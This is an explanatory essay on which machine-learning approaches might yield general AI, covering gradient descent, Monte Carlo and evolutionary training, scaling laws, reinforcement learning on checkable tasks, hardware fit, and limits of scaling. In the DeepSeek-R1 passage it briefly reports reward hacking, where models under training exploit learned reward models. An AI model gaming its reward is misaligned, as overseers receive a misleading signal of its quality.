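# Which machine-learning approaches could produce highly capable general AI, and how likely each is to succeed

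## What the approaches are and at which level they compete

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to data, instead of following rules fully written by a programmer. Most attempts to build general AI now use it. The goal is a highly capable general system, meaning a single AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work. Many authors call something like this "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), but their definitions vary. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set the threshold at the median human's level on most cognitive tasks. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, sets a considerably higher one, requiring a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist.

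Researchers have never agreed on a list of routes to highly capable general AI. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, the roboticist Brooks counts four main approaches since the 1950s: symbolic AI (facts and rules written as relations between symbols), neural networks, traditional robotics, and behaviour-based robotics, which he started. He gives neural networks five dates, from 1954 to 2006, because researchers repeatedly abandoned and revived them. He doesn't list evolution or Bayesian methods separately, though both have serious advocates. The four approaches also aren't strictly rivals, since a robot can run on a neural network.

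### Three choices inside a learning system

Domingos, in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, splits every learning algorithm into representation, evaluation and optimization. The representation fixes the hypothesis space, the set of functions that the learner can learn. Evaluation is the score that separates good functions from bad ones, and optimization is the procedure that searches for a function with a high score. Domingos remarks that most textbooks are arranged by representation, and that readers then overlook the other two.

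Arguments about general AI require a slightly different division, into three choices. The *model class* is Domingos's hypothesis space, the set of functions or programs from which the learner chooses. The *learning rule* is the procedure for choosing among them, together with the score it uses. The third choice is how the system uses computation when it answers, after training, which hardly matters for a spam filter but matters a great deal for a chess program. An *approach* is a combination of these choices that somebody proposes as a route to general AI.

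Neural networks are a model class. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. A network feeds the outputs of some neurons into others, and each setting of the weights gives a different function.

A Gaussian process is also a model class. It is a probability distribution over functions, defined by a mean and a kernel. The kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and so determines how strongly their outputs correlate. The standard method applies Bayes' rule instead of adjusting weights, turning the starting distribution into a *posterior*, an updated distribution that takes the data into account. A fixed kernel keeps the designer's measure of similarity, whereas a network can change its internal representation of the data as it trains, which is called *feature learning*.

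In program induction, the model class consists of programs, and the learner looks for one that produces the observed data. Changing one character can break a program completely, so gradient descent, the usual rule for training networks, doesn't carry over directly.

The usual learning rule is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that most reduces the error. Backpropagation makes this practical by computing the gradient for all of a network's parameters in one backward pass. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) and evolution are also learning rules. Planning and *test-time search* belong to the answering stage. In test-time search, a system generates and compares many candidates before it chooses one. This search benefits greatly from a *verifier*, a procedure such as a proof checker or a test suite that determines whether a candidate is right.

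| Approach | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Model class | Learning rule; computation at answer time |
| Gaussian processes | Model class, usually with Bayes' rule for learning | Choice of kernel; what to do with the predictions |
| Program induction | Model class | How to find the program |
| Gradient descent | Learning rule | Any model class with usable gradients |
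| MCMC | Learning rule | Model class |
| Evolution | Learning rule | Model class, and what exactly mutates |
| Planning, test-time search | Computation at answer time | The model that proposes or scores candidates |
| World models | What the model predicts | Model class; learning rule; how to plan |

World models are the hardest approach to place in this scheme. A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action, so its advocates mainly make a claim about what a system should learn. They still have to choose a model class and a learning rule, and many choose neural networks and gradient descent.

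Today's leading systems fill all three slots at once. Genewein and colleagues describe the current recipe, in which a large transformer (a neural network design for sequences) first learns by predicting human-generated data and then goes through several rounds of fine-tuning, partly by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Its developers then freeze the parameters, and the system uses extra computation for reasoning or structured search as it answers. Someone who favors "neural networks" and someone who favors "search" could both count such a system as an example of their approach.

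### One curve, several ways to fit it

A small example shows how much the level matters. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, trained a tiny network to draw one cycle of a sine wave, sin(2πθ), for θ between 0 and 1. The network has 30 hidden neurons and computes

f(θ) = Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢθ + cᵢ), summed over i = 1 to 30,

which leaves 90 adjustable numbers. Call the whole set w. The loss U(w) is the average squared gap between f and the sine wave at 1,000 points. The model class is now fixed, and what remains is to find a good w.

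*Gradient descent* calculates how U changes with each of the 90 numbers and moves them all a little way downhill:

w ← w − α∇U(w),

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the move.

*MCMC* does not need slopes. In the Metropolis version, which physicists developed in the 1950s to simulate molecules, the algorithm adds a small random number to each weight and computes the loss again. It keeps the change if the loss has not risen. If the loss has risen by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restores the old weights. The larger the constant β, the less likely it is to accept a given increase in loss. Over a long enough run, the algorithm visits each setting of the weights with a frequency proportional to e^(−βU), where U is the loss, so it produces a sample of networks in which those with lower loss appear more often. Under suitable assumptions about noise and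 about which weights are plausible beforehand, that distribution is the posterior.

*Evolution strategies* work with a population. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) contains a compact description: make N copies of the parent network, add different random noise εₙ to each, score every copy, and standardise the scores to get zₙ. Then shift the parent by the weighted average of the perturbations, which in its simplest form is

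w ← w + (α/N) Σ zₙεₙ.

Perturbations that scored well pull the parent towards them and bad ones push it away. The method only ever runs the network forwards.

All of these rules are ways to choose among the same curves. So comparing neural networks with evolution is confused, because a neural network is a thing to train and evolution is a way to train it. It would make sense to compare gradient descent with evolution, or networks with programs as the thing that evolves.

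Even the rules are not sharply distinct. Whitelam and colleagues call their method "neuroevolution", but it mutates a single network and applies the Metropolis test, so it is equally a Monte Carlo algorithm. They proved that for very small mutations of standard deviation σ, the weights on average follow the path of gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2. For the 90-weight network they used the strictest setting, which rejects every mutation that raises the loss, and the average of 1,000 runs closely followed a version of gradient descent with normalised steps. The proof is exact only as the mutation size approaches zero, and it doesn't cover populations whose members exchange information or schemes that mutate the network's wiring. The two methods can also need different amounts of computation to follow the same path. In that experiment, ten mutations moved the weights as far as one gradient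 step, which was deliberately tiny.

Gradient descent and Metropolis Monte Carlo compete at the same level because both are rules for training a network. In *Training neural networks using Metropolis Monte Carlo and an adaptive variant*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2022) used each rule to train the same 13,002-parameter network to recognise handwritten digits. Gradient descent reached about 96% accuracy and Metropolis Monte Carlo about 95%, with gradient descent learning faster. For networks with tens of millions of parameters, they found gradient-based methods considerably faster, but Monte Carlo also worked.

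Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) worked with far larger models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, they used evolution strategies instead of reinforcement learning to fine-tune every parameter of language models with billions of parameters. They present this as the first success of its kind at that size. The models were still neural networks, originally trained by gradient descent.

The other two choices can vary just as freely in the sine-wave example. A Gaussian process could fit the same 1,000 points without a neural network. If asked where the fitted curve peaks, the system could try many values of θ and report the one with the highest output. This is a simple form of search at answer time, and it works the same way whichever model produced the curve.

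### Search, learning and the price of computation

If the approaches are mostly parts, the next question is which parts deserve investment. The most cited answer is Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that exploit human knowledge of a problem, and by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation, and says researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them were fixed. He grants that building in knowledge helps in the short run, but claims that the gains then level off and that the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress.

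Sutton names two general methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily", search and learning. In chess, deep search on special hardware beat Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Some twenty years later, a Go program succeeded by combining search with a value function (an estimate of who is winning) that it learned by playing itself. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

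Sutton's test is whether a method keeps improving as computation grows, and a method from any of the three levels could pass or fail it. The essay does not say that bigger neural networks will win, though people often cite it that way. Hidden Markov models, the statistical methods that won in speech recognition, later lost ground to deep learning, so being the general method of the day does not guarantee lasting success. Sutton himself later criticised language models. For neural networks, researchers can quantify the improvement with a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that predicts a network's error from its size, its data and its training computation. The essay's evidence is suggestive at best, because it consists of four successes picked in hindsight and nobody has counted the general methods that received plenty of computation and failed.

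A sharper objection comes from Genewein and colleagues, who point out that brute-force search with more computation fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. They attribute the breakthroughs to more efficient search, achieved through better prior assumptions, heuristics and learned estimates of value. Domingos gives a reason to expect this. For a yes-or-no function of 100 binary variables, a million examples leave 2¹⁰⁰ − 10⁶ cases undecided, and without some assumption beyond the data no learner can do better on them than a coin flip. Even Sutton's account of vision keeps convolution, which builds in the assumption that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image. So the dispute seems to be over the narrower question of how much of the efficiency has to come from researchers and how much can be learned. Sutton would have researchers build in only the methods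 for finding it.

Bennett keeps Sutton's pair but calls it *search and approximation* rather than search and learning, because search can also learn, by going through hypotheses until one fits the data. In his account, search constructs a solution within a given structure, as route-planning software does with a map. Its answers can be checked, but searching a large space takes a lot of computation, and search tends to run one step at a time, which makes poor use of parallel hardware. Approximation adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs roughly match the training data. It handles noise well and runs well on current chips, but it is less reliable and needs huge amounts of data and energy. Bennett expects AGI to combine such tools, and cites AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as a simple case. Its networks estimated which moves were promising and who was winning,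 and search explored sequences of moves.

His renaming helps, but "search" still refers to two different processes. A learner can search through hypotheses during training, and a finished system can search through possible futures while it answers. Brooks recalls that Marvin Minsky, in 1961, treated pattern recognition, learning and planning as three ways to control search. Brooks thinks that pattern recognition and learning have since moved beyond search. If we count gradient descent as a search through weights, the claim that "search will win" rules out almost nothing.

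### What it would mean to succeed

The word "succeed" is similarly ambiguous. Someone who says that evolution or MCMC "could succeed" may mean that it would work given unlimited resources, which is a very weak claim. For example, the Metropolis rule, with finite β, samples the right distribution if it runs for long enough. An extreme case is AIXI, a mathematical agent that treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives more weight to the simpler ones, updates by Bayes' rule and plans for the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that no agent earns more reward on average across those environments under that weighting, and that no computer can run AIXI.

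Domingos warns against choosing a learner because of such guarantees, since the one that does best with infinite data often does worse with a finite amount. Almost every flexible model class comes with a theorem that it can represent any function, but he thinks we should ask whether it can learn the function. His example is parity, which is whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of ones. A weighted sum of kernels needs 2ⁿ terms to represent parity, or about a billion for 30 bits, while the size of a model with more layers only has to grow in proportion to n. Bennett similarly grants that scale will eventually work, but objects that this claim depends entirely on the word "eventually".

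Or the speaker may mean that the approach will be the first to produce highly capable general AI. That depends on money, chips and the number of people working on it as well as on the merits of the algorithm. An approach that runs well on graphics processors has an advantage that doesn't show up in theoretical results. The answer also depends on how people classify approaches. Genewein and colleagues count continual learning and much longer working memory as evolutions of the current paradigm, and reserve "paradigm shift" for changes such as completely novel architectures or optimization procedures. If a transformer with continual learning and a much longer working memory became the first highly capable general system, they would credit the current paradigm. A critic who had always said that transformers lacked those abilities would also claim success, with some justification.

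The weakest claim about an actual future system is that an approach will be a component of whatever works. More than one approach can be a component, as search and neural networks both were in AlphaGo. Their chances of being components can therefore add up to more than 100%, unlike their chances of being first when the approaches are defined so that only one can be first. A forecaster could consistently give gradient-trained networks a 95% chance of being part of the first such system, test-time search 85% and evolution 30%.

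## Neural networks trained by gradient descent: how they learn and why scale has paid

Developers make a large language model in two main stages. During pre-training, a transformer that starts with random weights learns to predict the next piece of a text. During post-training, it learns to be useful, and since 2024 a growing share of this stage has been reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Gradient descent changes the weights in both stages but optimizes a different score in each.

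### Predicting the next token

Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position, the network takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If it gave probability p to the actual next token, its loss at that position is −ln p. The loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, for a probability of 25% and zero for a probability of 100%. Training lowers the average loss over a huge body of text.

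The text itself supplies the correct next token, so nobody has to label the data and the training set can run to trillions of tokens. The task is also broader than it sounds, because the next token may depend on French grammar, the rules of chess, or a sum two lines earlier. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview of the rivals to language models, agrees with sceptics that, mechanically, these models predict tokens, but adds that they have had to build complex representations of language to do it this well.

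### What a gradient costs

Gradient descent uses the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. A simple way to estimate these rates is to change one weight slightly, run the network again, and repeat for every other weight. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), this takes n + 1 runs for n weights, so a model with 70 billion weights would need about 70 billion runs for a single training step. The estimates would also be inexact, because very small changes magnify rounding errors and large ones ignore the curvature of the loss.

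Backpropagation gets all the slopes at once by applying the chain rule backwards. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through a small case, the function

y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5.

For y = ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, the forward pass computes and stores ln 2 = 0.693, 2 × 5 = 10 and sin 5 = −0.959, which gives y = 11.652. The backward pass starts at y and computes how much y changes with each of these values: +1 for the logarithm, +1 for the product and −1 for the sine. x₁ affects y through the logarithm (slope 1/2) and the product (slope 5), so its total slope is 5.5. x₂ affects y through the product (slope 2) and the sine term (slope −cos 5 = −0.284), so its total slope is 1.716. In a network with billions of weights, the backward pass works the same way, computing each intermediate slope once and reusing it for everything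 that fed into that value.

According to the survey, computing a full gradient takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two or three times as much. In its timing test with 50 variables, the nudging method took about 29 times as long as one evaluation, and the backward method took about twice as long. The backward method's ratio barely changed between 8 variables and 50. Mathematicians call this the *cheap gradient principle*, and *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits the observation to Phil Wolfe.

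For a transformer with N parameters (its adjustable numbers, such as weights), the forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The backward pass takes about 4N, because each layer needs gradients for its inputs as well as its weights, as *CWM* (2025) explains. The total is about 6N, three times the forward pass, whether the model has a million parameters or 70 billion.

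Backpropagation needs extra memory to store the intermediate results used in the backward pass, unless it recomputes them. It also needs a usable gradient at every step of the computation. Evolution strategies have neither requirement, but they estimate the gradient only roughly.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

A pre-trained model continues text, and a plausible continuation of a maths problem may be another maths problem, or a wrong solution. Reinforcement learning changes which continuations the model is likely to produce. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this process in unusual detail. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training its pre-trained model DeepSeek-V3-Base with reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning.

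For each problem, the model writes 16 attempts, each with reasoning and a final answer. A program checks the answer against the known one, or runs the code against tests, and gives one reward for correctness and another for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all the attempts are in the right format, 4 of the 16 are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. A cap limits how much credit one update can give for shifting those probabilities, and a penalty discourages large departures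 from a reference copy of the model.

Over 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Its reasoning also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and the required format.

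DeepSeek avoided using reward models, which are trained to score answers, at this stage. A model under heavy training tends to find bad answers that such models score highly, a problem called *reward hacking*. But no simple program can grade an essay, and R1-Zero wrote poorly and mixed languages. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added readable worked examples, more supervised training and a second round of reinforcement learning that included reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the preference reward models only for the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because it had seen reward hacking when it trained with them for longer. So the method is most reliable where an answer is either right or wrong, which isn't the case in much skilled work.

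It also depends heavily on pre-training. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all score the same, so every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem. A network with random weights would almost never produce a valid solution. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes theoretical work showing that, in general, post-training can succeed only if the pre-trained model already gives good answers enough probability.

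### What ten times the parameters and data buys

Pre-training is where researchers have measured the returns to scale most carefully. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is what the network's limited size adds to the loss, and the third is what limited training data adds. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

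The original constants were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a re-analysis by the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the first fit had stopped too early, because its software averaged the errors where it should have summed them. Their version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

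The table applies it to a hypothetical model and the two real models that Hoffmann and colleagues compared, Gopher and Chinchilla. Training takes about 6ND operations.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
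| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data takes a hundred times the computation and lowers the loss by 0.088, or about 4%. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%. The percentage drop in loss is small because most of the loss is the floor E, which no model can remove. The part above the floor falls by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069.

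Small differences in loss can also accompany large differences in ability. By the same formula, Chinchilla's loss is only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher. This may help explain why companies pay to reduce loss by a few hundredths, but it is a single pair of models, and the formula doesn't predict exam scores or which new skills will appear.

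Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. They also estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year. They put the combined growth in effective computation at roughly tenfold a year, which amounts to a hundredfold gain in two years.

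*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had recommended spending most of any extra computation on model size, so that a budget ten times larger would go to a model 5.5 times as big trained on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this advice partly to a fixed training schedule that made shorter runs look worse than they were. By their analysis, parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, and Gopher's budget should have gone to a model a quarter of the size trained on four times the data. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Chinchilla was more than four times larger than the largest model used in their fit, so the comparison also tested whether their theory held beyond the range of its data.

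The formula shows why the even split works. On a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens. At the best split, the effects of these two changes on loss cancel out, which happens when aA/N^a equals bB/D^b. For Chinchilla, the re-fitted constants give nearly equal values, 0.0283 and 0.0275. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a widely used rule of thumb.

It is less clear how far ahead such a formula can be trusted. With the original constants, the imaginary model in the table would reach a loss of 1.806, which is below the re-fit's estimate of the lowest possible loss. That estimate has a standard error of 0.03, so the two fits don't flatly contradict each other, but it is too uncertain to show how much room for improvement is left. The form of the equation isn't settled either. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another one, which on one dataset had about a third of the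 Chinchilla formula's error when extrapolating in model size, though the two were about equally good at the furthest extrapolation on the same data. No curve of this kind can show whether lower loss will eventually amount to general intelligence.

### Scaling reinforcement learning and answer time

Developers now put computation into reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training computation. It also reports that the computation used for reinforcement learning increased more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

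Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours to find out what such increases buy. Their measure is the pass rate R, the share of attempts at held-out problems that succeed, and they found that it follows an S-shaped curve in computation C:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and k sets the steepness of the curve. If k were 1, ten times C_mid would give 91% of the gain and a hundred times would give 99%, and more computation beyond that would add almost nothing. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

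The ceiling depends on the training recipe, however, so researchers can raise it. Calculating the network's last layer at higher numerical precision, which basically just reduces rounding error, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The choice of loss function also changed the ceiling, while many popular tricks only helped the model reach it sooner. A bigger pre-trained model helped most. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) notes that the larger of the two models tested matched the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning.

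Later work is more cautious about prediction. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that most training runs never get near the plateau, so a straight line against the logarithm of computation fits the data about as well as the S-curve. Both fit closely, but in mathematics their forecasts were highly reliable only up to about twice the computation used for the fit, and in coding and planning they were noisier.

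Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, got much further with small networks that play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Raw game scores didn't extrapolate well, so they used chess-style ratings, counting a win for whichever agent scored higher on the same level. The ratings rose by roughly 220 to 240 points for every tenfold increase in computation, and the trend held up to a hundredfold increase. Even so, they argue against expecting such laws in arbitrary environments. In Craftax, the best model size sometimes shrank as the computing budget grew. They also note that a learning agent generates its own data, which changes as the agent improves, whereas the text used in pre-training is fixed.

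The other new way to use more computation is to apply it when the model answers a question. A model can reason for longer, write many answers and vote or check among them, or search through partial solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating these methods as one budget, because they use different amounts of computation and fail in different ways. For a single chain of reasoning, *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 open models and found that accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of computation, then levelled off, early on school-level arithmetic and much later on competition mathematics. More computation didn't help with problems that were beyond the models' abilities.

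Using more compute at answer time changes the best way to train a model. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the compute needed to run the model, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to generate each token, so a model half the size can produce twice as many attempts with the same compute. That is a reason to train a smaller model on far more data than the rule suggests. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by optimising training and repeated sampling together.

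### Why networks lead, and how much of it is hardware

The usual explanation for why neural networks are ahead includes feature learning as well as gradients that take little compute to calculate. In the 1970s, as Transformer recounts, researchers built a program to diagnose bacterial infections by asking doctors for their rules and coding hundreds of them. The program left out whatever the doctors knew but couldn't put into words. A network that learns its own features can pick up such unstated patterns from examples.

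Training on one task can also improve performance on others. Chinchilla trained on one objective and improved on many exams it wasn't trained for, and R1-Zero's gains in mathematics built on what its base model had learned from ordinary text. This saves a lot of work because developers don't have to start again for each skill. Transfer has limits, though, as R1-Zero's weak writing shows.

The remaining reason is that neural networks suit parallel hardware. Most of their computation is matrix multiplication, which splits into many simple calculations that a graphics processor (GPU) can do simultaneously. Unlike the others, this advantage could be luck. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses that term for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

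Her main example is the neural network itself, which lost the lottery for decades. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, but ordinary processors handle instructions largely in sequence and often had to wait for data to move to and from memory. The popular AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited hand-written logic, and she argues that this helped symbolic AI stay dominant. In the 2000s researchers repurposed GPUs, which were built for graphics and video games. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

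Hooker worries that the winners are now locking in their advantage. When she wrote, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for existing customers. She cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotation and the arrangement of parts better. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on accelerators built around matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion, an alternative to today's transformers, could have the same problem. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence the hardware by writing algorithms for chips still in development, which creates a market for them. This is true, but it is much easier for a field that already has money.

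Fit with the hardware explains the timing of neural networks' lead well, since the same ideas failed on one kind of machine and succeeded on another. It may also explain a good part of the transformer's lead over other kinds of neural network, because their gradients also take little compute and they differ from the transformer largely in how well they fit the chips.

It does much less to explain why people train networks by gradient descent. The cheap gradient principle is about the number of operations, so the advantage of three forward passes over 70 billion holds on any machine. The rival training rules also use the same hardware. Evolution strategies and Metropolis Monte Carlo mostly run networks forwards, which GPUs do very well, yet Monte Carlo still lagged behind gradient descent in the experiments by Whitelam and colleagues. Advocates of chips built for sampling would want the comparison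 repeated on their own machines, but they can't say that GPUs are bad at running the network.

Hooker's argument is harder to dismiss for approaches that don't use networks, but also harder to test. She concedes that it is hard to establish how an idea would have done on different hardware. A search through programs keeps branching and does different work on each branch, which GPUs handle badly. Its poor results on today's machines are therefore weaker evidence against it than the same results would be against evolution strategies.

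## Whether scaling today's networks is enough

Scaling laws predict a network's loss, and anyone who expects general AI to come from scaling has to believe a good deal more than that. Set out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Error keeps falling predictably as developers add parameters, data and computation.
2. Lower error brings general ability.
3. Developers can keep adding resources for long enough.
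4. Today's method isn't missing anything essential.

If all four premises are true, developers only need to continue what they are doing. Most critics accept at least one premise, and they differ in how far they reject the conclusion. *For the Record* (2023), an anonymous prediction posted weeks after ChatGPT's release, has a weak thesis, that deep learning won't be sufficient for superintelligence, and a strong one, that the first superintelligence won't contain any deep learning. The weak thesis alone would defeat the argument for scaling if it also holds for general AI.

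"Scaling" now often includes reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at answer time as well as pre-training, so premise 4 has become easier to defend but harder to test.

### From lower error to general ability

The first premise has the best evidence. The scaling curves for pre-training have held up well so far, although those for reinforcement learning flatten at a ceiling that depends on the training recipe. *Transformer* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and attributes much of the doubt to a hunch that such a crude strategy couldn't be enough.

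*In the long run, only the fundamentals matter*, an unfinished draft from about 2024 by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2020, accepts the straight-line trends but argues that they don't lead to AGI. Its author once extrapolated from the first three GPT models that GPT-7 would be something like AGI, but now thinks that even a GPT-1000 would lack important capabilities. The draft bases this view on a distinction between capability, or how well a system does a task, and intelligence, or how fast it improves for a given amount of data. Suppose the internet held 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ tokens instead of about 10¹³. A giant table of which words follow which might then win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and earn a trillion dollars a year, yet fail at anything its data didn't cover.

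This is less damaging than it looks, because a system is highly capable and general if it can do the work, so a table that did the work would count. But no real data set covers most cognitive work, because jobs keep producing problems that nobody has written about. Premise 2 therefore depends on how well networks generalise beyond their data.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, thinks today's models generalise dramatically worse than people. In an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he says he finds it hard to reconcile the models' high scores on difficult tests with their modest economic effect. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. A student who did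 nearly as well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

He also suspects that developers, who want good scores at launch, inadvertently design reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests. If so, rising scores are weaker evidence for premise 2 than they appear. He grants that pre-training made models better at nearly everything at once, as premise 2 predicts, but he considers the resulting skills unreliable.

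### Running out of text

Sutskever objects to the third premise because text is finite. By the draft's rough estimate, the internet holds 10 trillion tokens. The hypothetical model ten times the size of Chinchilla would need more than that, and a model ten times larger still would need 140 trillion.

A fixed supply of text wouldn't stop progress at once, because developers could still enlarge the network. By the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large network trained on 10¹³ tokens would have a loss only 0.037 above the floor, compared with 0.157 for Chinchilla. In principle, then, about three quarters of the removable error could still be eliminated. But nobody has tested the formula near that point, and even getting close would take an enormous amount of computation.

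The more practical reply is that developers no longer depend on text alone. Sutskever tells Patel that companies now spend more computation on reinforcement learning, which generates its own data, than on pre-training, though he bases this on what people say on Twitter. He adds that the model learns relatively little from each long attempt. Developers then run short of tasks with checkable answers, and he hears that all the companies have teams writing new ones. This makes premise 3 fairly plausible for mathematics, code and games, but much less certain for work that no program can grade.

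### How much data people need

Someone who heard speech at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would have heard about 790 million words by the age of 15. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, well over a thousand times as many. Sutskever accepts that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model, but says teenagers understand what they know more deeply and don't make the same mistakes.

The gap also appears outside language. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) estimates that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go purely by playing itself, played the equivalent of 44,750 years of Go. A writer for *Transformer* had to log 50 supervised hours to get a Florida driving licence, while Waymo's driving system has covered over 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones.

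Bigger networks need less data, but only up to a point. By the re-fitted formula, an infinitely large network would still need about 190 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, roughly a seventh of what Chinchilla used. The OpenAI researcher's draft calls the rate of improvement glacial and arrives at a ninefold reduction, which is also far short of a thousandfold.

Defenders of scaling can object that the comparison is unfair because evolution trained the human brain first. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. The draft adds that the genomic difference that could store such knowledge is at most 8 megabytes. Fitting a network the size of GPT-3 into that space would require 22,000-fold compression, while the experiment it cites achieved 361-fold. Evolution could still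 have found a better learning algorithm, which takes up little space, and both authors believe it did. Sutskever sees people as proof that such an algorithm exists.

Another reply, an economic one, is that developers train a model once and can then run as many copies as they have chips for, so they can accept a model that learns inefficiently. This holds for skills with plenty of training data, but not for what people learn on the job, such as the habits of one company's code, where a newcomer may have a few documents and a few weeks. Learning those skills depends on how much a model can learn after its training has finished.

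### Frozen weights

A model's weights are frozen when it is released, so it has to fit whatever it learns after release into its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that no context window can replace changing the weights.

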